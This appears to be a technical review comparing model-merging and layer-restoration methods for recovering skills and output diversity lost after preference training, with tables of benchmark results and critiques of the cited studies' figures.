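Lin and colleagues presented HMA in November 2024 at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. A short search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 turned up no independent re-test, although a paper that used HMA under a general label such as "merging" would be easy to miss.

Some later work cites the method without testing it. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) lists it among earlier remedies, but its main comparison includes only ways of choosing training data. Its results still show how much of a model's skill a developer can preserve without any averaging.

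They ran DPO on the harmlessness half of the public preference data that Lin and colleagues used, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training on the full set lowered the model's average score on five general tests by 5.42 points and raised its preference accuracy, the share of test pairs for which it gives the better answer a higher probability, by 8.67 points. Training on a random 5 per cent of the data lowered the average by only 1.08 points and still raised preference accuracy by 7.00. With 5 per cent chosen by their own method, BALIGN, the average fell by 0.93 points and preference accuracy rose by 10.82.

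Kim and colleagues did not try averaging, so these figures do not show which of the two approaches is better. But after a loss of about one point, HMA and uniform averaging both have little to recover, so the difference between them would be hard to measure.

The nearest thing to an outside test comes from *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), in which Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained two instruction-tuned models to be safer and compared several ways to limit the loss of other skills. One baseline, which they describe as weight interpolation, seems to use one shared ratio, so it tests averaging in general rather than unequal ratios. The table gives the results for DPO and for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on safety examples followed by DPO. StrongReject measures how well a model resists harmful requests, and IFEval is the instruction-following test from earlier. Higher is better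 on both.

| Model and training | StrongReject: before | after | averaged | IFEval: before | after | averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 56.59 | 97.66 | 73.22 | 67.28 | 41.22 | 63.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT then DPO | 56.59 | 99.87 | 83.29 | 67.28 | 43.25 | 62.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 44.83 | 63.60 | 50.12 | 64.33 | 63.22 | 62.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT then DPO | 44.83 | 95.53 | 73.44 | 64.33 | 51.94 | 60.44 |

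For Llama with DPO, averaging recovered 85 per cent of the lost IFEval score and kept 40 per cent of the safety gain. If the trade were proportional, these two shares would add up to 100 per cent. They add up to about 125 here, and to 140 and 125 in the two rows with SFT first, which supports the basic claim that averaging gives a better-than-proportional trade. The exception is Qwen with DPO alone, which had lost only 1.11 IFEval points. Averaging recovered none of them and gave up most of the safety gain.

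Sun and colleagues also report a combined score, the average gain. The averaged model scored below the unaveraged one in five of the six settings they tried, which include SFT alone. But the combined score is misleading. The printed values match an average of percentage changes over ten tests, so a test with a low initial score dominates it. For Llama with SFT then DPO, one safety test rose from 15.8 to 59.4. That test adds 27.6 points to a total of 19.74, so the other nine tests together lower the score. Sun and colleagues advise reading the individual results alongside the average.

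Their own method, OGPSA, works during training by removing from each safety update the component that would interfere with performance on a small set of general examples. It beat averaging on both StrongReject and IFEval in three of the four rows above. For Llama with SFT then DPO, it kept more safety (94.48 against 83.29) but scored lower on IFEval (57.67 against 62.11).

The averaging baseline has only one point per training run, so the comparison does not show whether OGPSA would beat the whole averaging curve. HMA would be easy to add to the same experiment, since it needs only the two sets of weights and a few thousand answers from the trained model. Running HMA and uniform averaging at several values of α would measure the gap between them on models outside the original study.

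## What other ways are there to search for per-layer ratios?

HMA fits about three ratios to answers from the aligned model. *AdaMerging* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead learns a ratio for every layer by making the model's predictions more confident. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) generates many blended models, scores them on a test, and uses the best scorers to choose the next batch. *LiNeS* (Wang, Favero and colleagues, 2024) skips the search and sets the ratios by a formula, so that they rise with depth.

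| Method | What it optimises | Numbers tuned | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMA | likelihood of the aligned model's answers | one per part, usually 3 | about 2,000 of those answers |
| AdaMerging | confidence of predictions | one per layer for each merged model | unlabelled examples of each task |
| Evolutionary merging | any test score | 6 in the main experiment | 1,069 problems with answers |
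| LiNeS | balance of new and old skills | 1 or 2 | scores on both, or none with a preset slope |

Lin and colleagues tried a modified AdaMerging on the alignment tax, and it did poorly. The evidence for the other two methods is less direct, because it comes mostly from merging models with different skills and from fine-tuning image classifiers.

### One ratio per layer, tuned for confidence

Yang and colleagues wanted to merge several models, each fine-tuned for its own task from the same pre-trained model. For layer l, they compute

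merged_l = pre_l + Σ_t λ_t,l · (tuned_t,l − pre_l)

where t runs over the tasks. The bracket holds what fine-tuning changed in that layer, and λ is the share of the change to keep. With only one fine-tuned model, this is the formula for uniform averaging with a separate α for each layer.

They choose the λs by minimising entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers:

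H = −Σ p·ln p

A model that splits its probability 50–50 between two options has an entropy of 0.69, and one that splits it 90–10 has 0.33. Entropy can be computed from the model's predictions without labels. The justification for using it is that on eight image tasks, predictions with low entropy also tended to have low error, with a rank correlation of 0.87.

At each step, the method runs a few unlabelled test images through the merged model and adjusts the λs but not the weights themselves. Every λ starts at 0.3 and can move by up to about 0.5 over 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, far more than HMA's published settings allow.

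Most of the gain came from using a separate λ for each layer. Merging eight CLIP image models with one shared λ gave an average accuracy of 69.1 per cent. Using one λ per task raised it to 71.1 per cent, and using one per task and layer raised it to 80.1 per cent. The eight separate models averaged 90.5 per cent on their own tasks. The learned λs were generally smaller in the lower layers, so those layers stayed closer to the pre-trained model.

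The weakness of entropy is that a confident wrong answer scores as well as a confident right one. When Yang and colleagues added a kind of speckled noise to the images in four datasets, AdaMerging still raised average accuracy from 56.1 to 62.8 per cent, but accuracy on the satellite photographs of EuroSAT fell from 49.1 to 30.8 per cent. Accuracy on EuroSAT also fell by 14 to 17 percentage points under two of the six other kinds of image damage they tried.

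This would be a serious problem for aligned models, because Hu and colleagues found that models are overconfident after post-training. If a starting model and its aligned version were merged by minimising entropy, most of the ratios would probably shift towards the aligned model, however much it had forgotten.

### The test on the alignment tax

Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by giving AdaMerging labelled data. They tuned 26 ratios, one for each layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, on reading comprehension questions, with average ratios of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The resulting models did poorly on common sense. The scores appear only in a plot, so the size of the shortfall is hard to state. The shortfall is a little surprising because RACE, which is in the common-sense group, is partly a reading test.

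They conclude that tuning on one skill does not protect the others. They add that nobody can collect data for every skill worth keeping, and that some skills, such as in-context learning (a model's ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt), have no obvious dataset. HMA needs only preference data, which a developer already has.

The practical point about data is good, but the experiment only weakly supports the broader conclusion because it tuned on a single skill. By contrast, Yang and colleagues tuned on six image tasks and measured accuracy on two left-out tasks, then repeated this with a different pair left out. Compared with using one shared λ, accuracy rose by 7 to 16 points on three of the four left-out tasks and fell by 2 points on the other. So per-layer ratios can carry over to new tasks, at least for images and when the tuning covers several tasks.

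Lin and colleagues' test also differs from HMA in both the number of ratios (26 instead of three) and the tuning data (reading questions instead of aligned answers). Tuning three ratios on the reading questions would show how much of the problem comes from the number of ratios. Tuning all 26 on reading and translation together, then testing common sense, would show whether broader data fixes the problem.

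### How tuning on one skill can cost another

A made-up four-layer model shows how this can happen. Suppose that keeping all of preference training's change in a layer (α = 1) lowers the score on each skill by a fixed number of points. Keeping part of the change lowers it proportionally less, and the losses from the layers add up. The average α must stay at 0.4, as in Lin and colleagues' test. Without such a rule, tuning on reading alone would set every α to zero and undo the preference training.

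| Layer | Reading points lost at α = 1 | Common-sense points lost at α = 1 | Equal α | α tuned on reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

With equal ratios, the model loses 0.4 × 16 = 6.4 points on each skill. Tuning on reading moves α to the layers where reading loses least, so its loss drops to 1 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.2 points. But common sense loses most in those layers, and its loss rises to 1 × 7 + 0.6 × 6 = 10.6 points. A developer who checked only the reading score would miss the increased loss in common sense.

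Fewer ratios would have limited the damage. If layers 1 and 2 shared one ratio and layers 3 and 4 another, each pair would lower reading by 8 points at α = 1. No choice of the two ratios could then improve reading at a fixed average, and common sense would not change. Because the coarser search cannot specialise, it also has less to gain.

The result depends on whether the two skills rely on the same layers. If the common-sense costs were 6, 2, 7 and 1 instead, the ratios tuned on reading would cut the common-sense loss from 6.4 points to 2.6, even though the search used no common-sense questions.

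HMA faces the same risk in reverse, which would explain why its reading scores fell as the number of parts grew. Using only a few ratios is a crude safeguard, but it works without data on the skills a developer wants to keep.

### Scoring whole models

AdaMerging and HMA use gradients to adjust the ratios, so they need an objective that changes smoothly with the ratios. Evolutionary search needs only a score for each candidate set of ratios, so it could optimise the reward directly, or a weighted sum of reward and test results.

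Akiba and colleagues used an algorithm called CMA-ES. It draws a batch of candidates, each a full set of settings, from a bell-shaped distribution. It then builds and scores the blended model for each candidate, and shifts and reshapes the distribution towards those that scored well. The batch size is 4 + ⌊3 ln n⌋, where n is the number of settings to tune, which gives 9 candidates for 6 settings and 13 for 26.

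Their main experiment merged three models with 7 billion weights, all fine-tuned from Mistral-7B. One was good at Japanese and two were good at mathematics in English. The search scored 1,000 blends on 1,069 mathematics problems in Japanese. The best blend then solved 52.0 per cent of 250 other problems, against 30.0 per cent for the best source model. The same merging recipe with standard settings solved 35.2 per cent, so the search clearly helped.

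It's less clear that varying the settings by layer helped. Their method allows separate settings for each layer, but the model they report uses two numbers for each source model, six in all. They tried several ways of grouping the layers and saw no notable improvement. They blame the small dataset, which is plausible. With 1,069 problems and a model that gets about half of them right, the standard error of one score is about 1.5 points, which can easily hide the small differences that come from adjusting one group of layers.

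This is a reason to be cautious about tuning many ratios to reduce the alignment tax. However, the three source models had very different skills, whereas an aligned model differs from its starting model by a fairly short period of training.

The search also left the merged model worse than the Japanese source model on JNLI, a Japanese test of whether one sentence follows from another. The score fell from 72.1 to 65.7, even though the average over nine Japanese tests rose from 66.1 to 70.5. The search scored merges only on mathematics, so a drop on JNLI did not count against them.

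Akiba and colleagues also used ordinary fine-tuning to train each source model on the same 1,069 problems, and this did more damage. The best result on the mathematics test was 43.2 per cent, but that model's average on the Japanese tests fell from 60.1 to 55.9. Tuning six numbers leaves far less room for forgetting than retraining a whole model.

They also ran a search that leaves each layer's weights unchanged and chooses which layers from two models a token passes through, and in what order. With 64 layers available and up to three uses of each, the search makes 192 yes-or-no choices and also sets scaling factors for the connections between layers. Starting from the blend that had scored 52.0, it reached 55.2, a gain of about eight problems out of 250. However, the Japanese average fell back to 66.2 and the merged model grew to 10 billion weights, which makes the method a poor fit for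 someone who only wants to recover skills in a model of the same size.

Evolutionary search also takes a lot of compute. Scoring 1,000 blends on 1,069 problems means generating over a million answers, and a search aimed at reducing the alignment tax would need reward scores as well. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), Bayesian optimisation gives competitive results with far fewer trials when only continuous mixing ratios need tuning. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next candidate. It works poorly for choosing the order of layers, but per-layer averaging doesn't change that order.

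### Reading the mix from the weights

Some methods use only the two checkpoints. *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (Irsoy, Cheng and colleagues) scales down the change that instruction tuning made to a base model, because that change can hurt the model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt. This amounts to uniform averaging with the pre-trained model. *Timber* (2025) also partly reverts the change, but bases its adjustments on the weights' effective rank.

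Effective rank estimates how many independent directions a weight matrix really uses. The usual calculation takes the strength of each direction (its singular value), divides each by the total to get shares, and raises e to the entropy of the shares. Two directions with equal strength give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4 because the matrix mostly uses one direction.

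Timber's premise is that post-training is superficial, since the effective rank of a model's weight matrices hardly changes between the base and instruction-tuned versions. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) challenges this with a control that adds random changes to a base model, matching the overall size of the changes from its real post-training.

Effective rank is a poor guide to how much post-training changed a layer, because it barely moved even when the random changes broke the model. Those changes shifted it by only 0.50 per cent, but accuracy on a set of test questions fell from 59.5 per cent to 4.1 per cent. The real post-training shifted it by even less, 0.13 per cent, and raised accuracy to 64.5 per cent.

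Timber could still work in practice for reasons other than the stated one. One could test this by comparing it with scaling back the whole change by a single ratio, running both at several strengths and plotting their trade-off curves. If Timber's curve is no better, its way of choosing what to revert is no improvement on scaling everything back equally.

### Letting the ratio rise with depth

The rule in LiNeS is even simpler. Wang and colleagues start from the idea that the lower layers of a network hold general features and the upper layers hold features specific to a task. They therefore keep less of the fine-tuning change in the lower layers:

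α_l = γ + (1 − γ)·(l − 1)/(L − 1)

Here L is the number of layers and γ is the ratio for the lowest layer. In a 26-layer model with γ = 0.2, α is 0.2 in layer 1, about 0.58 in layer 13 and 1 in layer 26.

They tried this on CLIP, fine-tuned separately on each of eight image tasks. The table gives average accuracy on the task each model was trained for and on the other seven.

| Model | Trained task (%) | Other tasks (%) |
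|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 48.3 | 48.3 |
| Fine-tuned | 90.5 | 38.0 |
| Fine-tuned, with LiNeS | 90.3 | 48.0 |

The scaled models recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, but their accuracy on the trained task fell by 0.2 points. Reversing the slope, so that the upper layers moved back the most, sharply lowered accuracy on the trained task. The good results required data from the other tasks, because Wang and colleagues picked γ for each model by balancing its scores on the trained task and the others.

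Wang and colleagues also used a preset slope, without tuning it for each model. For 70 image models fine-tuned on ImageNet, the ratio rose from 0.5 in the lowest layer to 1 in the highest. Combined with averaging, this gave a better trade-off curve than uniform averaging on ImageNet and five of its variants. Outside Lin and colleagues' work, this may be the most direct evidence that unequal ratios beat equal ones. They also applied LiNeS to language models trained by RLHF, but to merge models aligned with different rewards, not to recover lost skills.

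It is uncertain whether the slope would suit the alignment tax, partly because the formula with γ always gives an average ratio of at least 0.5, whereas Lin and colleagues recommend 0.2. The more general version of LiNeS solves this by using one number for the lowest layer and another for the rise. For example, a ratio that rises from 0 to 0.4 averages 0.2.

The more serious worry is that layers depend on each other. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) swapped layers between base and instruction-tuned versions of five language models. The tuned upper layers added 2.44 logits to the measured effect when placed on top of the tuned lower layers, but only 0.76 on top of the base model's lower layers (logits are the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities). If preference training works similarly, keeping the upper layers aligned while moving the lower ones far back toward the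 base model could lose much of the gain in reward.

In image models, both LiNeS and the ratios that AdaMerging learned keep the lower layers closer to the pre-trained model, but the hand-set ratios that beat uniform averaging in OpenLLaMA-3B did the opposite. This could reflect a real difference between classifying images and training on preferences, or it could be an accident of the few combinations that Lin and colleagues tried.

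A small grid search would show whether the ratio should rise or fall from the lowest layer to the highest in a given model. The grid could use average ratios of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and for each one change the ratio between the lowest and highest layers by −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2 or 0.4. This gives 15 blended models, including three ordinary uniform averages, and none needs any training. Scoring them all for reward, reading, common sense and translation would show which slope works best at each average and how much it improves on a uniform ratio.

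## What happens when whole layers are returned to their pre-trained weights?

Returning a run of middle layers to their pre-trained weights makes a model's answers much more varied but slightly lowers their quality. The evidence comes mainly from two studies of models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Neither study was designed to recover skills such as translation or reading, and their evidence about those skills is weak.

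Restoring whole layers is the same as averaging with every ratio set to 0 or 1. Each layer's weights therefore come unchanged from some stage of training, and only the combination of layers is new.

Restoration also goes further back than HMA, because it undoes instruction tuning as well as preference training.

The choice between pre-trained and instruction-tuned weights matters because both instruction tuning and preference training can make a model repetitive. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) covers 13 models from the OLMo 3 family, whose developers publish a checkpoint after each training stage. The models trained to reason at length lost more variety during supervised fine-tuning, which includes instruction tuning, while the conversational models lost more during preference training with DPO. Returning layers only to their weights from before DPO would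 therefore recover a different share of the lost variety in each group.

### Choosing layers with random digits

*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (Zhang, Wang and Soh, 2026) introduces Selective Layer Restoration, which replaces one run of consecutive layers in an aligned model with the same layers from the pre-trained model. A 32-layer model has more than four billion possible sets of layers but only 528 such runs, few enough to test them all.

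Scoring hundreds of models on stories would still be slow, and judging stories is subjective, so the researchers built a proxy task called Constrained Random Character. Each prompt asks the model to reply with only a random integer or letter from a stated range, such as 0 to 5, and there are 20 prompts of each kind. The researchers read off the probability the model gives to each possible first token, so it doesn't have to write anything.

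Write V for the set of valid answers and p(v) for the probability of answer v. The two scores for a prompt are:

validity: Q = Σ p(v), summed over V

diversity: D = −Σ q(v)·ln q(v), where q(v) = p(v)/Q

Validity is the chance that the model obeys the instruction. Diversity is the entropy of its choice among the valid answers, which is highest when they are all equally likely. Both scores are averages over the prompts.

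Suppose an aligned model, asked for a digit from 0 to 5, assigns a probability of 0.90 to 3 and 0.02 to each of the other five digits. Its validity is 1.00 and its diversity is 0.49. A restored version assigns 0.40 to 3, 0.10 to each of the other digits, and the remaining 0.10 to words such as "Sure". Its validity drops to 0.90, but its diversity rises to 1.58, close to the maximum of ln 6 ≈ 1.79.

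The search keeps only runs whose validity is at least 90 per cent of the aligned model's, then picks the one with the highest diversity. The restored model in the example would narrowly meet the validity threshold. The search takes half an hour to an hour on one GPU.

The task is very narrow, since it explicitly asks for randomness, depends on a single token, and tests no knowledge. But it did show room for improvement in all three aligned models. None was on the trade-off curve, because for each of them some restored version did better on diversity or validity without doing worse on the other. Extending a run of restored layers upwards from a fixed first layer steadily raised diversity and gradually lowered validity.

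The table lists the chosen runs. Zhang and colleagues number layers from zero, so their layer 12 is the thirteenth. The last column is the average aligned weight across all layers.

| Model | Layers in the model | Layers restored | Number restored | Average α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 12–17 | 6 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 12–27 | 16 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 17–27 | 11 | 0.74 |

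All three runs of layers start about 40 per cent of the way up the network. Llama's and Gemma's end well below the top layer, while Qwen's continues to the top.

### Jokes, poems and stories

Zhang and colleagues then used these runs, without further tuning, on tasks where variety is useful. Each model wrote 32 answers to each of 300 prompts, 100 each for jokes, poems and stories. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored the quality. The diversity score was one minus the average similarity of the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The baseline averaged every layer with the pre-trained model at the same ratio, chosen on the same proxy task.

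Restoring whole layers to their pre-trained weights raised diversity by an average of 42.5 per cent and lowered quality by 2.1 per cent across the three models and three kinds of writing. Zhang and colleagues report that uniform averaging raised diversity by 27.3 per cent and lowered quality by 6.0 per cent.

Their full table of scores matches the figures for restoration, but it gives about 24 and 7 per cent for uniform averaging. One entry probably explains the gap in diversity. Gemma's joke score under uniform averaging is 0.190 with a standard deviation of 0.048, exactly the same as Qwen's under restoration, and it is the only one of the nine scores in which averaging lowered diversity. If it were about 0.25, the average would be 27.3. Qwen's diversity scores for poems are also identical to those for stories under all three methods, but they differ in a repeat at a higher temperature,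 so one row is probably a copy of the other.

These slips do not change the ranking. Restoration beat uniform averaging on both quality and diversity in six of the nine comparisons, and on one of the two in the other three. The six wins on both scores are stronger evidence than the averages, because moving along the same trade-off curve would improve one score only by lowering the other.

The averages also depend heavily on Qwen. Restoration doubled the diversity of Qwen's jokes, though uniform averaging raised it even more. Uniform averaging also cut the quality of Qwen's poems by 20 per cent and of its stories by 15 per cent. For Llama and Gemma alone, the average quality loss was 2.9 per cent for restoration and 4.3 per cent for uniform averaging, a much smaller gap than with Qwen included.

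A developer who wants variety should try raising the temperature first, since it is easy to change. In the same study, raising it from 1 to 1.5 on the untouched aligned models increased diversity by roughly 25 per cent, excluding the doubtful Qwen row, and the judge's scores rose by about 4 per cent. The sampling method helped by discarding any token less than a tenth as likely as the top one, which keeps out most nonsense. Restoring layers increased diversity more than raising the temperature, and combining the two increased it further. At a temperature of 1.5, the restored models were still about 42 per cent more diverse than the aligned ones.

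### Questions with many right answers

The clearest results come from 40 questions that each have many correct answers, such as naming a national park in the United States. Each model answered every question 128 times. Precision is the share of answers that were correct, and coverage is the share of all correct answers that the model gave at least once.

| Model | Precision (%): aligned | averaged | restored | Coverage (%): aligned | averaged | restored |
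|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.6 | 98.1 | 96.8 | 20.4 | 28.5 | 46.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9 | 97.7 | 97.8 | 8.6 | 12.4 | 22.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.4 | 99.3 | 97.8 | 9.6 | 12.1 | 30.7 |

Restoring the layers more than doubled coverage in each model and lowered precision by about two points. In the paper's sample answers to the national park question, the aligned Llama named Yellowstone all eight times, while the restored version named eight different parks. Wrong answers cannot raise coverage, so a model can't score well by answering erratically, as it might if the measure were the distance between embeddings.

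Changing the prompt can work nearly as well as restoring layers. Zhang and colleagues also tried verbalized sampling, which asks a model to list several answers with a probability for each. With four answers per reply, the aligned Qwen reached a coverage of 24.8 per cent at a precision of 97.8, slightly better than the restored Qwen without the prompt. Restoration did better than the prompt in Llama and Gemma, and using both gave the highest coverage in all three models. The prompt makes every reply longer, whereas a restored model takes no more computation to run than the aligned one.

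### The maths problems that the aligned model had failed

The third test comes closest to measuring a lost skill. It counts how often a model solves a school maths problem from the GSM8K dataset within a given number of attempts.

| Model | One attempt (%): aligned | averaged | restored | 64 attempts (%): aligned | averaged | restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 | 13.6 | 15.4 | 66.3 | 80.0 | 94.7 |
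| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4 | 28.0 | 32.2 | 72.6 | 76.8 | 90.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.1 | 8.3 | 21.2 | 26.3 | 44.2 | 84.2 |

These apparently enormous gains come from 100 problems per model that the aligned model had got wrong when it always picked its most likely next token. Any other model would look good on such a set, even one no better at maths.

Suppose models A and B each solve 800 of 1,000 problems, and 750 of those are the same. On the 200 problems that A failed, B solves 50, or 25 per cent, and A solves none. Likewise, A solves 25 per cent of the problems that B failed. Zhang and colleagues left out the problems that the aligned model had solved, so their test cannot measure how many of those the restored model now gets wrong.

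The comparison with uniform averaging has a milder version of the same problem, because a blend that stays closer to the aligned model will share more of its mistakes. Restored models did often find a correct solution given many attempts, which is useful if something else can check the answers. Finding out whether restoration recovers maths skill would require running the full GSM8K test.

### Restoring the lowest or the highest layers instead

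To check that the choice of layers mattered, the researchers restored the same number of layers at the bottom of each model and then at the top, and repeated the open-ended questions.

Restoring the lowest layers barely changed coverage, which fell from 20.4 to 20.1 per cent in Llama, from 8.6 to 7.9 in Qwen and from 9.6 to 9.4 in Gemma. In Qwen, the restored layers made up 16 of the 28. The loss of variety in these models seems to have little to do with the lower layers. Lin and colleagues got better scores by averaging the lowest eight layers alone, but they measured reward and skills rather than variety, so the findings do not conflict.

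Restoring the highest layers increased variety, but less than the chosen run did, and it made more answers wrong. Llama's precision fell to 90.1 per cent and its coverage reached 27.4. For Gemma, the figures were 95.1 and 23.0.

The worst result was for Qwen, whose precision fell to 69.5 per cent. Zhang and colleagues single it out as the most notable case of damage, but it can't be right as described. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, so its highest 16 are layers 12 to 27, the same layers as the chosen run. The two rows should therefore describe the same model, yet one has a precision of 69.5 per cent and the other 97.8 per cent.

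Sampling noise is far too small to explain the gap of 0.28. Precision on individual questions had a standard deviation of about 0.2, so the average over 40 questions has a standard error of about 0.03. The chosen run of layers may be a misprint, since Gemma's run also ends at 27. Or the control may have replaced more than the layers, such as the final step that turns the top layer's output into token probabilities. Either way, layers 12 to 27 are not a reliable choice for Qwen unless the search is repeated. The results for Llama and Gemma do not have this problem.

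### Which way does the averaging ratio run?

The tuned ratios for uniform averaging are also confusing. Zhang and colleagues define the blend as α times the pre-trained model plus (1 − α) times the aligned one, and report α values of 0.85 for Llama, 0.50 for Qwen and 0.90 for Gemma. If the formula is correct, the Gemma blend is 90% pre-trained model.

The published values are probably the aligned model's share of each blend, not the pre-trained model's share, as the printed formula implies. Under that formula, Qwen's even mix would contain the largest share of the aligned model and should have changed the least, but it lost the most quality in poems and stories. The Gemma blend had almost the same precision and coverage as the aligned model. Hu and colleagues' results also support this reading, since a Gemma-3 blend that was 60 per cent pre-trained lost nearly half its score for following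 instructions.

Two methods with a similar average α undo similar amounts of training, though the match isn't exact because training doesn't change every layer by the same amount. In Llama, restoration has an average α of 0.81 and uniform averaging has 0.85, yet restoration reached a coverage of 46.1 per cent against 28.5. This is good evidence that unequal ratios can do better than equal ones, at least for variety. In Gemma the averages are 0.74 and 0.90, so part of restoration's advantage there may come from undoing more training.

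### Aligned layers below, pre-trained layers above

Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026), in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, use a simpler layer swap. They keep layers 1 to i of the aligned model and take all later layers from the pre-trained model, so the ratio is 1 up to layer i and 0 after it. The choice of i determines how much of each model the merge contains.

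They tried every possible split in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28, producing 31 and 27 merged models respectively. Each merged model wrote ten answers to each of 500 inputs per task. The four tasks were translating Japanese into English, summarising articles, writing stories and continuing a dialogue.

The researchers measured two kinds of diversity. Lexical diversity is variety in wording, measured by how few short word sequences the ten answers share. Semantic diversity is variety in meaning, measured by the average distance between the answers' embeddings. Two answers that make the same point in different words would count as lexically but not semantically diverse.

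As the split moved up and more layers came from the aligned model, semantic diversity generally moved from the pre-trained model's level to the aligned model's. Nearly all the merges were more semantically diverse than the aligned model.

Lexical diversity was less predictable. At some splits it was higher than in either source model, from 2 of 31 splits for Llama 2 in dialogue to 25 of 31 for Llama 2 in stories. The merges cannot have inherited the increase from either model. It may come from the join, where upper layers receive input they did not receive in training, which may make next-word predictions less certain. More varied wording is not always better, and the researchers did not measure quality for stories and dialogue.

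### The comparison with temperature

For translation and summarisation, Sumita and colleagues did measure quality, using standard scores that compare an answer with a reference text. They plotted quality against diversity for the merges and for both source models at 11 temperatures from 0 to 2. They then compared the hypervolume of each set, which is the area its points cover above a fixed reference point. They set the reference point at the lower diversity and the lower quality of the two source models at a temperature of 1. For example, if the reference point has a diversity of 0.40 and a quality of 0.70, a single point at 0.50 and 0.80 covers 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

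The table gives hypervolumes in thousandths.

| Model and task | Diversity | Merges | Pre-trained, temperature varied | Aligned, temperature varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, translation | lexical | 43.80 | 11.89 | 15.98 |
| Llama 2, summaries | lexical | 25.99 | 2.16 | 9.64 |
| Qwen2.5, translation | lexical | 5.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5, summaries | lexical | 1.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 2, translation | semantic | 17.61 | 7.12 | 7.71 |
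| Llama 2, summaries | semantic | 10.34 | 2.83 | 3.34 |
| Qwen2.5, translation | semantic | 11.53 | 11.99 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5, summaries | semantic | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The merges clearly won in Llama 2. In Qwen they won on wording, but on meaning they did no better than the pre-trained model with its temperature adjusted, which needs no merging.

The comparison somewhat favours the merges. A set of 31 points tends to cover more area than a set of 11, although this alone probably doesn't explain a threefold gap. The researchers also sampled without filtering out unlikely tokens, and quality fell sharply above a temperature of 1. With such a filter, Zhang and colleagues found that quality held up at 1.5, so temperature sampling with a filter would probably have done better against the merges.

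### What the missing chat templates do to the Qwen results

Developers train aligned models with a chat template, special markers that show where a user's message ends and the reply should begin. Sumita and colleagues instead prompted every model with plain text ending in a cue such as "Translation:". This is the normal way to prompt a pre-trained model, but it is unusual for an aligned one.

The aligned Qwen scored lower than its pre-trained version on both translation and summarisation, and the researchers think the missing template is the likely cause. Every merged Qwen beat the aligned one on quality, but merging may not have recovered a lost skill, since the aligned model may have done badly because of the format rather than the translation. A rerun with the template would show whether there was any loss to recover.

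The zeros in the table are a sign of the same problem. The pre-trained Qwen had better quality than the aligned one, so it would have covered some area if its wording had also been more varied. It covered none, so the aligned Qwen's wording was at least as varied, and on that measure the merge had no lost variety to restore.

Llama 2 showed a more ordinary pattern, with translation quality generally falling as more aligned layers were replaced with pre-trained ones.

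### The reversed order

Sumita and colleagues also built the opposite merges, with the pre-trained model's layers below and the aligned model's above. If only the number of pre-trained layers mattered, it would make no difference which end they came from.

When both orders were split at the same layer, the original order had significantly higher lexical diversity than the reversed order at 27 to 30 of the 31 splits in Llama 2, depending on the task. In Qwen it was higher at 22 to 26 of the 27 splits in three tasks, but at only 9 in translation. The number of pre-trained layers cannot explain this. If it did, the reversed order would be more varied when Llama 2 is split at layer 25, because it then has 25 pre-trained layers and the original order has only seven. In every setting, some of the reversed merges had less varied wording than the aligned model.

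As the reversed merges included more pre-trained layers, their semantic diversity rose towards the pre-trained model's but almost never exceeded it. The researchers conclude that lexical diversity depends more on the lower layers and semantic diversity more on the upper ones, and call their results "largely consistent" with this. The semantic results fit that conclusion, but they would also fit a simpler explanation, that any pre-trained layers help, because merges in both orders became more diverse as the share of pre-trained layers grew.

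The two orders would not give symmetric results in any case, because the reversed merges put tuned upper layers on top of pre-trained lower ones, where they work less well. In the layer swaps of *Same Targets, Different Computation*, tuned upper layers ranked the tuned model's preferred token first in 51.3 per cent of cases when the lower layers were also tuned, but in only 22.3 per cent when the lower layers were pre-trained.

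This explains why the reversed merges lose some aligned behaviour, but not why their wording became so repetitive. The overconfidence Hu and colleagues found after post-training may persist in the aligned upper layers even when their input is unfamiliar, causing the model to repeat phrases. Measuring the entropy of the next-token probabilities in both orders would test this.

### Why the two studies favour different layers

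Zhang and colleagues ended up restoring the middle layers of Llama and Gemma, while Sumita and colleagues always restored every layer from some point to the top. The difference comes partly from which layers each method could restore. Every merge by Sumita and colleagues includes the highest pre-trained layer, so they could not have found that restoring only the middle was best. The search by Zhang and colleagues included runs of layers that reach the top, but for Llama and Gemma it selected runs that stop earlier.

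The prompts and scores also differ, and this probably matters more. The random-digit task uses the chat template and requires a reply of exactly one valid character. If the upper layers control the form of a reply, restoring them would immediately reduce validity, and the search would reject those runs. The fall in precision when Zhang and colleagues restored the top layers of Llama and Gemma fits this explanation. Sumita and colleagues used prompts that suit a pre-trained model and compared the answers with reference texts, so losing the upper layers' chat training lowered their scores much less.

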